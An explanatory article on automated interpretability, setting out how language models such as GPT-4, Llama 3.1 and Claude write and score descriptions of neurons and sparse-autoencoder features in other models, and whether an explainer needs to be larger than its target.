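# Language models explaining the internals of models their own size or larger

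## What one language model explains when it explains another

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another model respond to or do. A language model computes its answers with billions of numbers that were set by training, not written by people, so its developers cannot find out from the code why it gave a particular answer. They have to study its parts, and there are too many for people to examine one at a time. The largest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 307,200 neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a short description of each one.

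GPT-4 was far larger and more capable than GPT-2. Since then researchers have narrowed the gap, and in some cases the explainer is the smaller model. Some have a model explain a copy of itself. In one set-up in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model describes the internal states of an 8-billion-parameter model. This matters because the models people most want to check are the strongest ones, and no stronger model exists to explain them.

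### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and swaps each token for a list of numbers, a vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that turns up often in this research, the vector has 4,096 entries. It then passes through 32 layers, and each layer adds something to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the step as

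*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the vector after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ is the output of the layer's attention block and *m*ᵢ the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention moves information between tokens. The MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into a score for every token that might come next.

Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Each block only adds to it, so at any layer it equals the starting vector plus everything earlier blocks have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For example, the word "bank" enters the model as the same vector whether the sentence is about money or rivers. Attention then brings in information from the words before it, and some layers later the vectors for the two meanings differ.

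An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Activations change with every input, whereas the parameters, which are set during training, stay the same.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Inside an MLP block, the model multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a much longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. Each entry in the long list is a neuron, and its activation on a given token is a single number. Listing the words that raise a neuron's activation often fails to explain it, because many neurons respond to several things with no apparent connection. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat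 this as a hypothesis, and cite work in which neurons came to respond to unrelated things even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

Concepts that do not correspond to single neurons may still correspond to directions in the vector space. The activation of a direction on a token is the dot product of that direction with the token's residual-stream vector, so it is high when the vector points that way. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a direction that is active on the tokens Tokyo, NYC and Paris, for which a fitting explanation is "city names".

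The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few components. Given an activation *x*, it computes a long list *f* = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *c*), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and then a reconstruction *x̂* = *W*ᵈ*f* + *d*. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b*, *c* and *d* to minimise

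‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large totals in *f*, which pushes most of its entries to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Each entry of *f* is an SAE feature, and each feature has its own direction, which the autoencoder adds to the reconstruction when the feature is on. The autoencoders that Li and colleagues use for Llama 3.1 8B have about 131,000 features per layer, or 32 for every entry of the residual stream. Training doesn't label the features with meanings, so someone has to work out afterwards that a particular feature is about cities, for example.

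A circuit is a set of such parts together with the connections through which they produce some behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They traced a path from features for Dallas to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, and when they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They say their method gives them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

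Arora and colleagues found much the same circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using plain neurons and descriptions written by a language model. Their tracing picked out 257 neurons. From these, they hand-picked 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, such as "various Texas locations", and sorted them into six groups. Turning a group up or down changed the model's top answer in line with the group's supposed role for every group except the one labelled "state". The machine-written descriptions did predict what the neurons do, but the sample was favourable because they had chosen these neurons for their meaningful descriptions.

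### Target, explainer and simulator

The target is the model under study, which papers also call the subject or the donor. The explainer, also called the verbalizer, decoder or oracle, is the model that writes the description. Many studies add a simulator to check the description. The simulator reads the description and a text, without access to the target's activations, and predicts how strongly the described neuron or feature will respond to each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

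Given the explanation "city names" and the sentence "She flew from Tokyo to Paris in May", a competent simulator predicts high activations on Tokyo and Paris and roughly zero elsewhere. If the feature's actual activations follow that pattern, the score is close to 1. If the feature responds only to Asian cities, it doesn't activate on Paris, and the score drops.

A low score can result from a bad description or from a simulator too weak to use a good one, and some neurons may have no short description. The score alone doesn't distinguish these causes. High scores can also mislead. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, discusses a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation.

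### What the explainer has to go on

The oldest method gives the explainer example texts. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) summarises how Bills and colleagues ran the target on 50,000 texts, kept the 20 on which a neuron was most active, and asked the explainer to describe what the neuron fires on. Because the explainer never handles the target's vectors, any model that reads well can do this, whoever built it. The target's size matters only if larger models have parts that are harder to describe.

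Example texts show what activates a unit but not what the unit then does. The announcement of OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) describes a hypothetical neuron that is active on full stops, which might signal that the next word needs a capital letter or might count sentences. *From Input to Output* (2026) therefore calls for separate descriptions of what activates a unit and what effect it has. Its example is a feature that is active on "cat" and "kitten" and that, when researchers amplify it, makes the model more likely to produce words like "cute" and "lovely".

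Another method gives the explainer the activation itself. Researchers copy the vector out of the target, insert it into the explainer's input in place of a word's vector, and ask the explainer what it means. Moving an activation from one run into another is called patching. Two early techniques, Patchscopes and SelfIE, use an explainer with no special training. Li and colleagues fine-tune the explainer on thousands of SAE features that already have labels, so it learns to answer "city names" when it receives the city direction. If the explainer's vectors have a different number of dimensions from the target's, they use a learned linear map to convert the target's vectors.

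*Universal Activation Verbalizer* uses a more elaborate map, an adapter, which turns one activation into several vectors that the explainer reads as if they were words. Without seeing the text, the explainer then answers questions about it, such as what profession a person in it had. The paper describes the result as a readout of the information in an activation, not a causal explanation. An activation can contain a person's profession even if the target doesn't use that information.

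An explainer can also run experiments on the target. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposes several explanations of a feature, writes texts that should activate it, runs them through the target, and keeps, drops or rewrites each explanation based on the results. Neuronpedia, a public database of features, described one feature of Qwen3-4B as responding to English contractions with "n't". The feature responds to "can't", but test texts with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it at all.

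GPT-5 wrote the explanations for both methods throughout the comparison, so the improvement came from the testing and not from a stronger explainer. On one layer of a 20-billion-parameter target, accuracy at generating texts that activate the feature rose from 0.12 to 0.67, though with only ten features sampled per layer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, likewise found that agents that test rival hypotheses improve on one-shot labels. A comparison of large and small explainers therefore has to hold the amount of testing fixed, so that gains from testing are not attributed to size.

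### What "larger" can mean

Papers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, but "larger" often refers to a model's width, meaning the length of its residual-stream vector, or to its general capability. These three measures agree less closely than one might expect. The figures below are from *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), except the parameter counts of the two gpt-oss models, which are from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

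| Model | Parameters (billions) | Layers | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 8B | 8.0 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Qwen 14B | 14.2 | 48 | 5,120 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 | 24 | 2,880 |
| Gemma 27B | 27.2 | 46 | 4,608 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 46.7 | 32 | 4,096 |
| Llama 70B | 70.6 | 80 | 8,192 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 | 36 | 2,880 |

The widest model here does not have the most parameters, and gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b share the smallest width. Both gpt-oss models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token. The larger model uses 5.1 billion and the smaller uses 3.6 billion, so the larger has 5.6 times the total parameters but only 1.4 times the active ones. On a 2025 mathematics competition with tools, the smaller model scored slightly higher (98.7% against 97.9%), but on hard science questions without tools it scored lower (71.5% against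 80.1%).

Width matters when the explainer receives the activation, but not when it reads example texts. A vector of 8,192 numbers must be converted to fit into a slot for 4,096. Conversion may be needed even when the widths are equal, because two models trained separately can represent "city" along different directions.

Capability also depends on when a model was built. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) estimated that the best open models doubled their capability per parameter about every 3.3 months. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that by 2026 a model with 7 billion parameters could match a 2023 model with 70 billion on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. But across 93 open models, accuracy on obscure facts rose with the logarithm of the parameter count (*R*² = 0.91), and newer models showed no detectable advantage over older ones of equal size.

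A small recent model can probably explain features that require only common knowledge, but it may fail on those that require rare knowledge. It can recognize that Tokyo, NYC and Paris are cities. If a feature responds to the villages of a single Norwegian valley, the same model may reason well but lack the information needed to identify what the names have in common.

### The question and four views of it

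Researchers disagree about whether explanations get worse as the target reaches or passes the explainer's size, and about which kind of size is responsible if they do. Some think the explainer should be stronger than the target, because a weaker model will miss or misdescribe whatever it can't understand. Others think the explainer's size hardly matters once researchers have divided the target into small enough parts, because a feature for city names is as easy to label in a huge model as in a small one. Li and colleagues argue that a model has privileged access to its own internals, so a fine-tuned copy of the target can explain it better than a more capable outside model can. Sceptics doubt that the explanations reveal much about the internals, because an explainer can often produce a convincing one from the input text or its existing knowledge.

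## The view that the explainer should be stronger than the explained

An explainer can only name a pattern that it recognizes. Suppose a neuron is active on passages in which a chess player gives up a piece for a better position. A model with little knowledge of chess will label the neuron "chess", which is true but far too broad. A stronger model may label it "positional sacrifices". On this view, the problem gets worse as the target gets larger, because larger models presumably have parts that respond to subtler patterns, and an explainer no better than its target may not recognize them.

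In May 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. OpenAI wanted to automate alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In its post, it hoped that as future models became more intelligent, "we will find better explanations". The explainer was already much larger than its target. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters, and Atkinson and Feucht cite an unofficial estimate of about 1.75 trillion for GPT-4.

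### How OpenAI explained and scored a neuron

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, reused OpenAI's code and describe how it chose the examples. OpenAI ran the model on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with the highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht's summary gives different counts.)

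GPT-4 saw each excerpt as a list of tokens with a number beside each one. OpenAI produced these numbers by replacing negative activations with zero, scaling the rest to run from 0 to 10 and rounding them to integers (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*). If a neuron was active on fewer than a fifth of the tokens, the prompt also listed the active tokens separately, so that GPT-4 did not have to find them among long runs of zeros. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

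To test the description, OpenAI used GPT-4 again, this time as a simulator that predicted the neuron's activation, from 0 to 10, on every token of new excerpts. One kind of test set had five random excerpts. The other also had five excerpts on which the neuron was highly active, because many neurons are active so rarely that a random sample may not activate them.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations *a* and the simulated ones *s*, taken over all the tokens of all the test excerpts together:

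*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[ Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² · Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² ]

Here *ā* and *s̄* are the averages. For an invented example, take a neuron that responds to parts of the day, and a test text of five tokens:

| | On | Monday | morning | she | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Simulated from "parts of the day" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulated from "words about time" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

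The real activations average 1.8, and their squared distances from that average add up to 48.8. For "parts of the day", the simulated values average 2, their squared distances from that average add up to 80, and the numerator is 62. The score is 62/√(48.8 × 80), or 0.99. For "words about time", these figures are 4, 120 and 44, and the score is 44/√(48.8 × 120), or 0.57.

Wrongly marking "Monday" lowers the score a lot, while the simulator's prediction of 10 where the real value was 8 barely affects it, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions. If the text were instead "In the morning she left", with the same activations, both descriptions would lead to the same prediction, (0, 0, 10, 0, 0), and both would score 0.99. An over-broad description loses points only if the test text happens to contain something that it wrongly covers.

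OpenAI also had a more demanding test, ablation scoring. It runs the target with the neuron's real activations replaced by the simulated ones and measures how far the target's predictions for the next token move. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which in words is

1 − (shift in predictions with simulated activations) / (shift in predictions with the neuron fixed at its average)

where both shifts are averages over many texts. A score of 1 means that the simulated activations leave the target's output unchanged, and 0 means that they are no better than a constant. This was too expensive to run on every neuron. OpenAI found that correlation tracked it reasonably well and used correlation for most of the work. Human judges also tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations.

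### Scores were low, for people as well

Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) report in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* that the average score was about 0.15. OpenAI found that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but said that most of these were not very interesting. It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 had failed to understand. A stronger explainer has the most to offer with neurons in GPT-2 XL that depend on context in ways that are easy to miss from a list of tokens and numbers. Pichat and colleagues mention one that is active on "had" when a sentence describes how things might have turned out differently, and one that is active when a text breaks a sequence, as in 1, 2, 3, 5.

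OpenAI also had contractors write explanations. These were better than GPT-4's, so a stronger model might do better too. But Pichat and colleagues note that the human explanations also scored low, far below 1. The contractors could read the excerpts well, so a lack of intelligence in the explainer can account for only part of the shortfall. The rest must come from the neurons, the five excerpts or the simulator.

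OpenAI also raised scores without changing the explainer. It asked GPT-4 to suggest possible counterexamples to its own explanation, ran them through the target model, and had GPT-4 revise the explanation using the resulting activations. So some of the errors occurred because GPT-4 had been given too little evidence.

### What happened when OpenAI varied the sizes

OpenAI varied the size of each of the three models. Atkinson and Feucht summarise the results:

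- With larger explainers, scores rose, but slowly.
- Larger simulators predicted activations better, though by human evaluation they still did worse than people.
- With larger targets, scores "plummet".

The rise with explainer size is the most direct support for the view. Lee and colleagues measured one step of it by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 explain random GPT-2 XL neurons. They also tried a simpler prompt, which showed each excerpt as ordinary text followed by a list of its most active tokens. Five of the researchers rated explanations of neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. They used a scale from 1 to 5 and didn't know which prompt had produced each explanation.

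| Explainer | Prompt | Simulation score, random neurons | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI's original | 0.096 | 3.49 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI's original | 0.121 | 4.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | Simplified | 0.125 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4 | Simplified | 0.124 | 4.40 |

GPT-4 was clearly better with the original prompt. With the simplified prompt, its lead disappeared in the simulation score and mostly disappeared with the human raters. Much of GPT-4's advantage seems to have come from coping with an awkward format, which is a real ability but not the one this view is about. The comparison is imperfect because the two explainers worked on different random samples of neurons, and a GPT-3.5 model did the simulating, which may have favoured explanations by GPT-3.5. Still, rewriting the prompt helped the weaker model as much as replacing it with GPT-4 would have. Similarly, in the later *Building Fast,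 Evaluating Slow* (2026), which used the same kind of score, settings of the explaining and scoring pipeline affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did.

The simulator result complicates the other two, because a better simulator raises the score of an explanation that hasn't changed. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) took GPT-4's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and had Jev, a newer commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, simulate the neurons from them. The average score rose from 0.160 with GPT-4 as simulator to 0.197 with Jev. Chen also tried Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whose scores were not distinguishable from GPT-4's by the usual correlation, although it was worse at ranking tokens by activation. Since an open model with 8 billion parameters came close to the GPT-4 of 2023 at this task, OpenAI's curve for simulators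 did not measure a need for size alone.

### Why larger targets scored worse

The drop in scores with target size fits the view, since explanations got worse as the target got closer to its explainer, but does not establish it. GPT-4 was far more capable than every target in the comparison. If explanations fail when a target catches up with its explainer, scores should not have dropped while the gap was this large. Someone who holds the view can reply that the gap matters by degrees, and that even a weak target becomes harder to explain as it improves. That may be right, but it is a different claim. It means that larger models are harder to explain, whoever does the explaining, and it gives no special importance to the point where the two models are equal. To separate the two claims, researchers have to vary the explainer and the target together, as some later experiments do.

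OpenAI guessed that later layers are harder to explain. Scores in GPT-2 XL fell with depth, and Lee and colleagues found the 1,000 best-explained neurons mostly in the early layers. A plausible reason comes from earlier work, cited by Pichat and colleagues, in which the first layers of a language model responded more to the form of individual words, and later layers more to grammar and meaning across a sentence. A neuron that combines the results of thirty earlier layers may be harder to describe and simulate than one that responds to "together" after "get". Larger models usually have more layers (the smallest GPT-2 has 12), so they have more neurons this far from the input. If depth is the cause, the average score falls as target models get larger, even though no single layer has become harder to explain.

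Depth doesn't always have the same effect. *SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains a model to explain SAE features, tested an early, a middle and a late layer of Gemma 2 27B. Explanations were worst for the middle layer, as in Gemma 2 9B, and results varied more between layers in the larger model. The steady decline OpenAI saw may therefore be specific to neurons, or to GPT-2 and related models.

Neurons with several meanings are another likely cause. OpenAI asked for a short explanation, and no short explanation fits a neuron that is active on five unrelated things. In one experiment, OpenAI kept the explainer and the target model the same and changed only the unit being explained. The researchers picked a random direction in the activation space of layer 10 and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. They then adjusted the direction so that its real activations correlated better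 with the simulated ones, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons of the same layer.

That figure is somewhat inflated, because the procedure moves the direction toward its explanation. GPT-2 XL also may not use the directions the procedure finds. But the result does show that GPT-4 could describe and predict directions in that layer when they had simple descriptions. OpenAI also improved scores by training the target with a different activation function (the simple nonlinear step inside each neuron), again without changing the explainer.

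*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* measured how well people could interpret the units of nine image models and found no effect of scale. This is weak evidence about GPT-2, since image models differ from language models in many ways, but it suggests that the parts of larger networks need not be harder to interpret.

### Errors in the highest-scoring explanations

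All of these comparisons depend on the simulation score. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a high score means that an explanation is true. They found about 1,700 neurons in OpenAI's data whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and drew 300 of them at random. These explanations were GPT-4's best by that score, and they described a model much weaker than GPT-4.

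They treated each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything that fits the description and on nothing else. To test the first half, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each, then checked whether the neuron was active on them. To test the second half, they searched a large body of text for passages on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the rest.

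On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words that fit its description (precision), and 50% of the words that activated it fit the description (recall). The F1 score, which combines the two figures for each neuron, averaged 0.56, where 1 is perfect. F1 was zero when Huang and colleagues paired the explanations with random neurons, so GPT-4's explanations were informative, though wrong about half the time.

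GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "days of the week", but the neuron was also active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and it often wasn't active on a day of the week without "on" before it. Another neuron, supposedly for small or minor changes, was about equally active on "major", "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues found at least six such cases of opposites among the 100 explanations they inspected. In most errors, the neuron was active on a coherent set of words unrelated to the description, as one would expect if it had several meanings. Descriptions of form, such as spelling, had a precision of 0.78, against 0.62 for the others.

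The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, however faint. The simulation score depends mostly on strong activations, and OpenAI had said only that a score of 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour. An explanation could therefore be right about the strong activations and still have low recall. This doesn't excuse low precision, though, because a description is wrong if the neuron isn't active at all on a third of the words that supposedly activate it.

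Among the 300 neurons, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so a neuron with a score of 0.95 was no more likely to have a high F1 than one with a score of 0.82. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over such a narrow range tend to be small, so the score may still be useful over its full range.

### How a wrong explanation can get a high score

Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" and the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The test set has five excerpts on which the neuron is highly active, all containing "2000", and five random ones. The test reveals the mistake only if "2001" appears in at least one of the random excerpts. If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of this is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p* for small *p*. When one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001",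 the test reveals the mistake about one time in 200. Their own test reveals it immediately, because half of the words on its list would be "2001".

The same weakness affects comparisons of explainers, and here it supports the view. Random web text rarely mentions chess, so the explanations "chess" and "positional sacrifices" would get more similar scores than they deserve. If stronger explainers improve on weaker ones mainly by being more specific, the simulation score won't reflect much of the improvement, and the slow rise OpenAI saw may understate what a stronger explainer adds. According to Zhang and Wang, OpenAI researchers warned in 2024 that scoring broad explanations too highly becomes a bigger problem as units become rarer and more specific. If larger models do have more specialised parts, this problem would affect them most.

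Chen's analysis also raises doubts about the level of the scores. OpenAI's published test sets list the five high-activation excerpts first. Chen wrote a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five excerpts and 0 for every other token, without reading the explanation or the text. Over the 400 neurons, the rule scored 0.227, against 0.160 for GPT-4, and it beat GPT-4 on 287 of them. GPT-4 didn't have access to the order of the excerpts, so it couldn't have used this shortcut. The result shows that a predictor can reach a score of this size by identifying roughly which excerpts activate a neuron, without identifying which words in them do.

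The explanations still affect the score. When Chen shuffled them, so that Jev simulated each neuron from another neuron's description, Jev's average score dropped from 0.197 to 0.017. Chen also found no proof that published rankings based on such scores are wrong. OpenAI's curves may well slope in the right direction, but the score is too crude to measure how much better one explainer is than another.

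### Whether the explanations identify neurons that matter

A neuron can be active on numbers without affecting what the model does with them. Huang and colleagues tested for this effect by swapping activations between two runs. They gave GPT-2 XL the text "The year after 2023 is", but set certain neurons to the values they have for "The year after 2000 is". If the model uses those neurons to represent the year, it should now answer 2001. The researchers built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, places and other common concepts, and kept only those that GPT-2 XL could already solve. About 80,000 of GPT-4's explanations, 27% of the total, mention one of these concepts.

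For each concept, the researchers chose groups of neurons in three ways: at random, by GPT-4's explanations and their scores, and by how closely each neuron's real activations followed the relevant words in the test texts. On most tasks, swapping the neurons GPT-4 had labelled changed the model's answer about as often as swapping random ones. GPT-4's labels did better than random selection only for numbers. Neurons chosen by their real activations had far more effect, so the model contained influential neurons that GPT-4's explanations had failed to identify. In the first layer, the top 20% of the neurons chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

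The comparison somewhat disadvantages the explanations, because the third method used activations from the test texts. Single neurons may also be the wrong units to study, since Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping one neuron was enough to change the answer.

A more capable explainer might not have done better on this test. With the same five excerpts, a stronger model could have described more precisely what activates the neuron, but it would still have had to guess how the neuron affects the output.

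## The view that small enough parts can be explained by a model of any size

An explainer that works from examples describes one neuron or feature of the target model at a time. It reads a few dozen short texts in which researchers have marked the words that activate that part, and it describes what the marked words have in common. A larger target has more parts, so describing them all takes longer, but each part can be as easy to describe as one in a smaller model. On this view, the difficulty of explaining a part depends on how complicated the part is, not on the size of the target.

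The argument fails if the parts are complicated, and neurons often are, because many respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping to give each pattern its own feature, which a short description could then explain.

### How EleutherAI describes and scores features

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, using autoencoders for two open models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each autoencoder has 16,000 or more features, of which fewer than 60 are active on any one token. Most of the team worked at EleutherAI, which had released a first version of the method in 2024.

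They ran each target on 10 million tokens of text and recorded which features were active where. For each feature, they gave the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the active tokens between markers and the activation strength of each listed underneath. The explainer then wrote a short description of the feature. They put the cost at $200 per million features.

Scoring the descriptions by simulation would have taken far more compute, because a simulator has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that most of this effort is wasted on SAE features. A feature is zero on nearly all text, so a good description mainly has to predict whether it is active, not how strongly. They therefore replaced the numbers with yes-or-no judgements.

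In detection scoring, a scorer model reads the description of a feature with five unmarked passages at a time, and answers 1 for each passage where it predicts the feature is active and 0 for each of the others. The test has 100 passages that activate the feature, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that don't. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives about 0.5.

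Fuzzing tests a description against single words. Every passage has marked tokens, but some have the wrong tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. If the description is "city names" and the sentence is "She flew from Tokyo to Paris in May", the right answer in detection is 1. In fuzzing, it is 1 if "Tokyo" and "Paris" are marked, and 0 if "flew" and "May" are marked.

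The two scores can differ. One feature of Gemma 2 9B was active on verbs such as "is" in sentences like "this is technically correct syntax". Its description, which began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The description identified the right kind of word, but such verbs occur almost everywhere, so it didn't help predict which passages activate the feature.

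For 100 passages, detection takes about 17,000 input tokens and fuzzing about 20,000. Simulation takes 105,000 in its most efficient form, which needs the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the tokens of its own prompt, and the providers of the best closed models don't give access to these. Scoring 100,000 features with Llama 70B cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and $3,600 by simulation. The less expensive methods don't seem to give worse scores. When people rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text, their ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

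### Features against neurons

Paulo and colleagues also used their method on neurons, counting a neuron as active on a token only if it was among the 32 most active. The table gives median scores, with Llama 70B as both explainer and scorer.

| Target | Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Features, autoencoder with 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Features, autoencoder with 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
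| Gemma 2 9B | Neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Features, autoencoder with 262,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Any | Random description | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Switching from neurons to features raised the detection score in Llama from 0.53 to 0.83, with the target and explainer unchanged. This is the best evidence for the view, since the explainer's descriptions went from near failure to fairly reliable when the units were simpler.

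*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test and got a less favourable result. A language model wrote new texts from each description, and the unit's activations on these were compared with its activations on random texts. The clarity score is the absolute value of 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the chance that a written text activates the unit more strongly than a random one. In Gemma 2 2B, clarity averaged 0.67 for neurons and 0.57 for SAE features. Features still did better on purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only with the described concept (0.69 against 0.61).

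Many feature descriptions were roughly right but imprecise. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but was described as "belt". A scorer can use that description to recognise most of the active passages, but if a model uses it to write new sentences about belts, those sentences won't activate the feature. SAE features therefore seem harder than neurons to describe exactly, even if they seem easier to describe roughly.

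### Where the gains from a larger explainer level off

Paulo and colleagues then varied the explainer. The figures are again medians, and the simulation scores and the human-written descriptions each cover only 100 features.

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
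| Person | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B, which has nearly nine times as many parameters, raised the detection score by 0.04. Replacing Llama 70B with Claude, then one of the strongest models available, added almost nothing. The target appears to have been Gemma 2 9B, which is slightly larger than Llama 8B. If so, Llama 8B achieved about 80% of Llama 70B's improvement over random descriptions while explaining a model larger than itself. Scores varied much more between features than between explainers. With Llama 70B as the explainer, the middle half of the features had fuzzing scores from 0.67 to 0.86.

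Paulo and colleagues point out that Claude might have done better with a prompt written for it. The scorer is a more serious problem. When they kept the descriptions the same and replaced Llama 70B with Llama 8B as scorer, fuzzing fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and detection from 0.74 to 0.70, the same drops as from using Llama 8B as the explainer. If a study uses one model for both jobs, a lower score could come from either. Scores may also level off because the scorer can't use the extra detail in a better description. Puri and colleagues found that, among passages GPT-4o rated as clearly expressing a concept, Llama 3.2 1B agreed on 21%, Llama 3.1 8B on 86% and Llama 3.3 70B on 93%.

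The detection results deserve more weight than the fuzzing results. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* compared scores for the same features with two explainers, Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini. In an 8-billion-parameter target, stable differences between features accounted for 85% of the variance in detection scores but only 13% in fuzzing scores. Small gaps in detection scores are still hard to interpret, because the average for a smaller target ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 depending on the collection of texts. That range is nearly as large as the gap between Llama 8B and Llama 70B.

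### A tuned 8-billion-parameter explainer

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation, kept neurons as the unit to explain and improved the explainer and the simulator. Their target model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 458,752 neurons.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, with different examples in each prompt, and the description with the highest simulation score was kept. For one neuron that is active on the letters "ab", five candidates scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The best one listed word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB". The explainer could find the pattern, but a single attempt would probably have failed.

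Because a large prompted model would have been too slow to score so many candidates, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict the activation of every token directly, as an integer from 0 to 10. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions, had it write 25 candidates for every neuron in the target, and used the winners for 8,000 neurons to train another copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as an explainer. The same 8-billion-parameter model served as target, simulator and explainer. The explainer received only marked texts, not activation vectors, so it had no special access to the target's internals.

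The tuned Llama explainer scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini, which scored well above the untuned version. The untuned GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 candidates per neuron to match the tuned one's results with 50. A small model can therefore explain neurons at least as well as a more capable general model, although it learned from descriptions that the more capable model had written.

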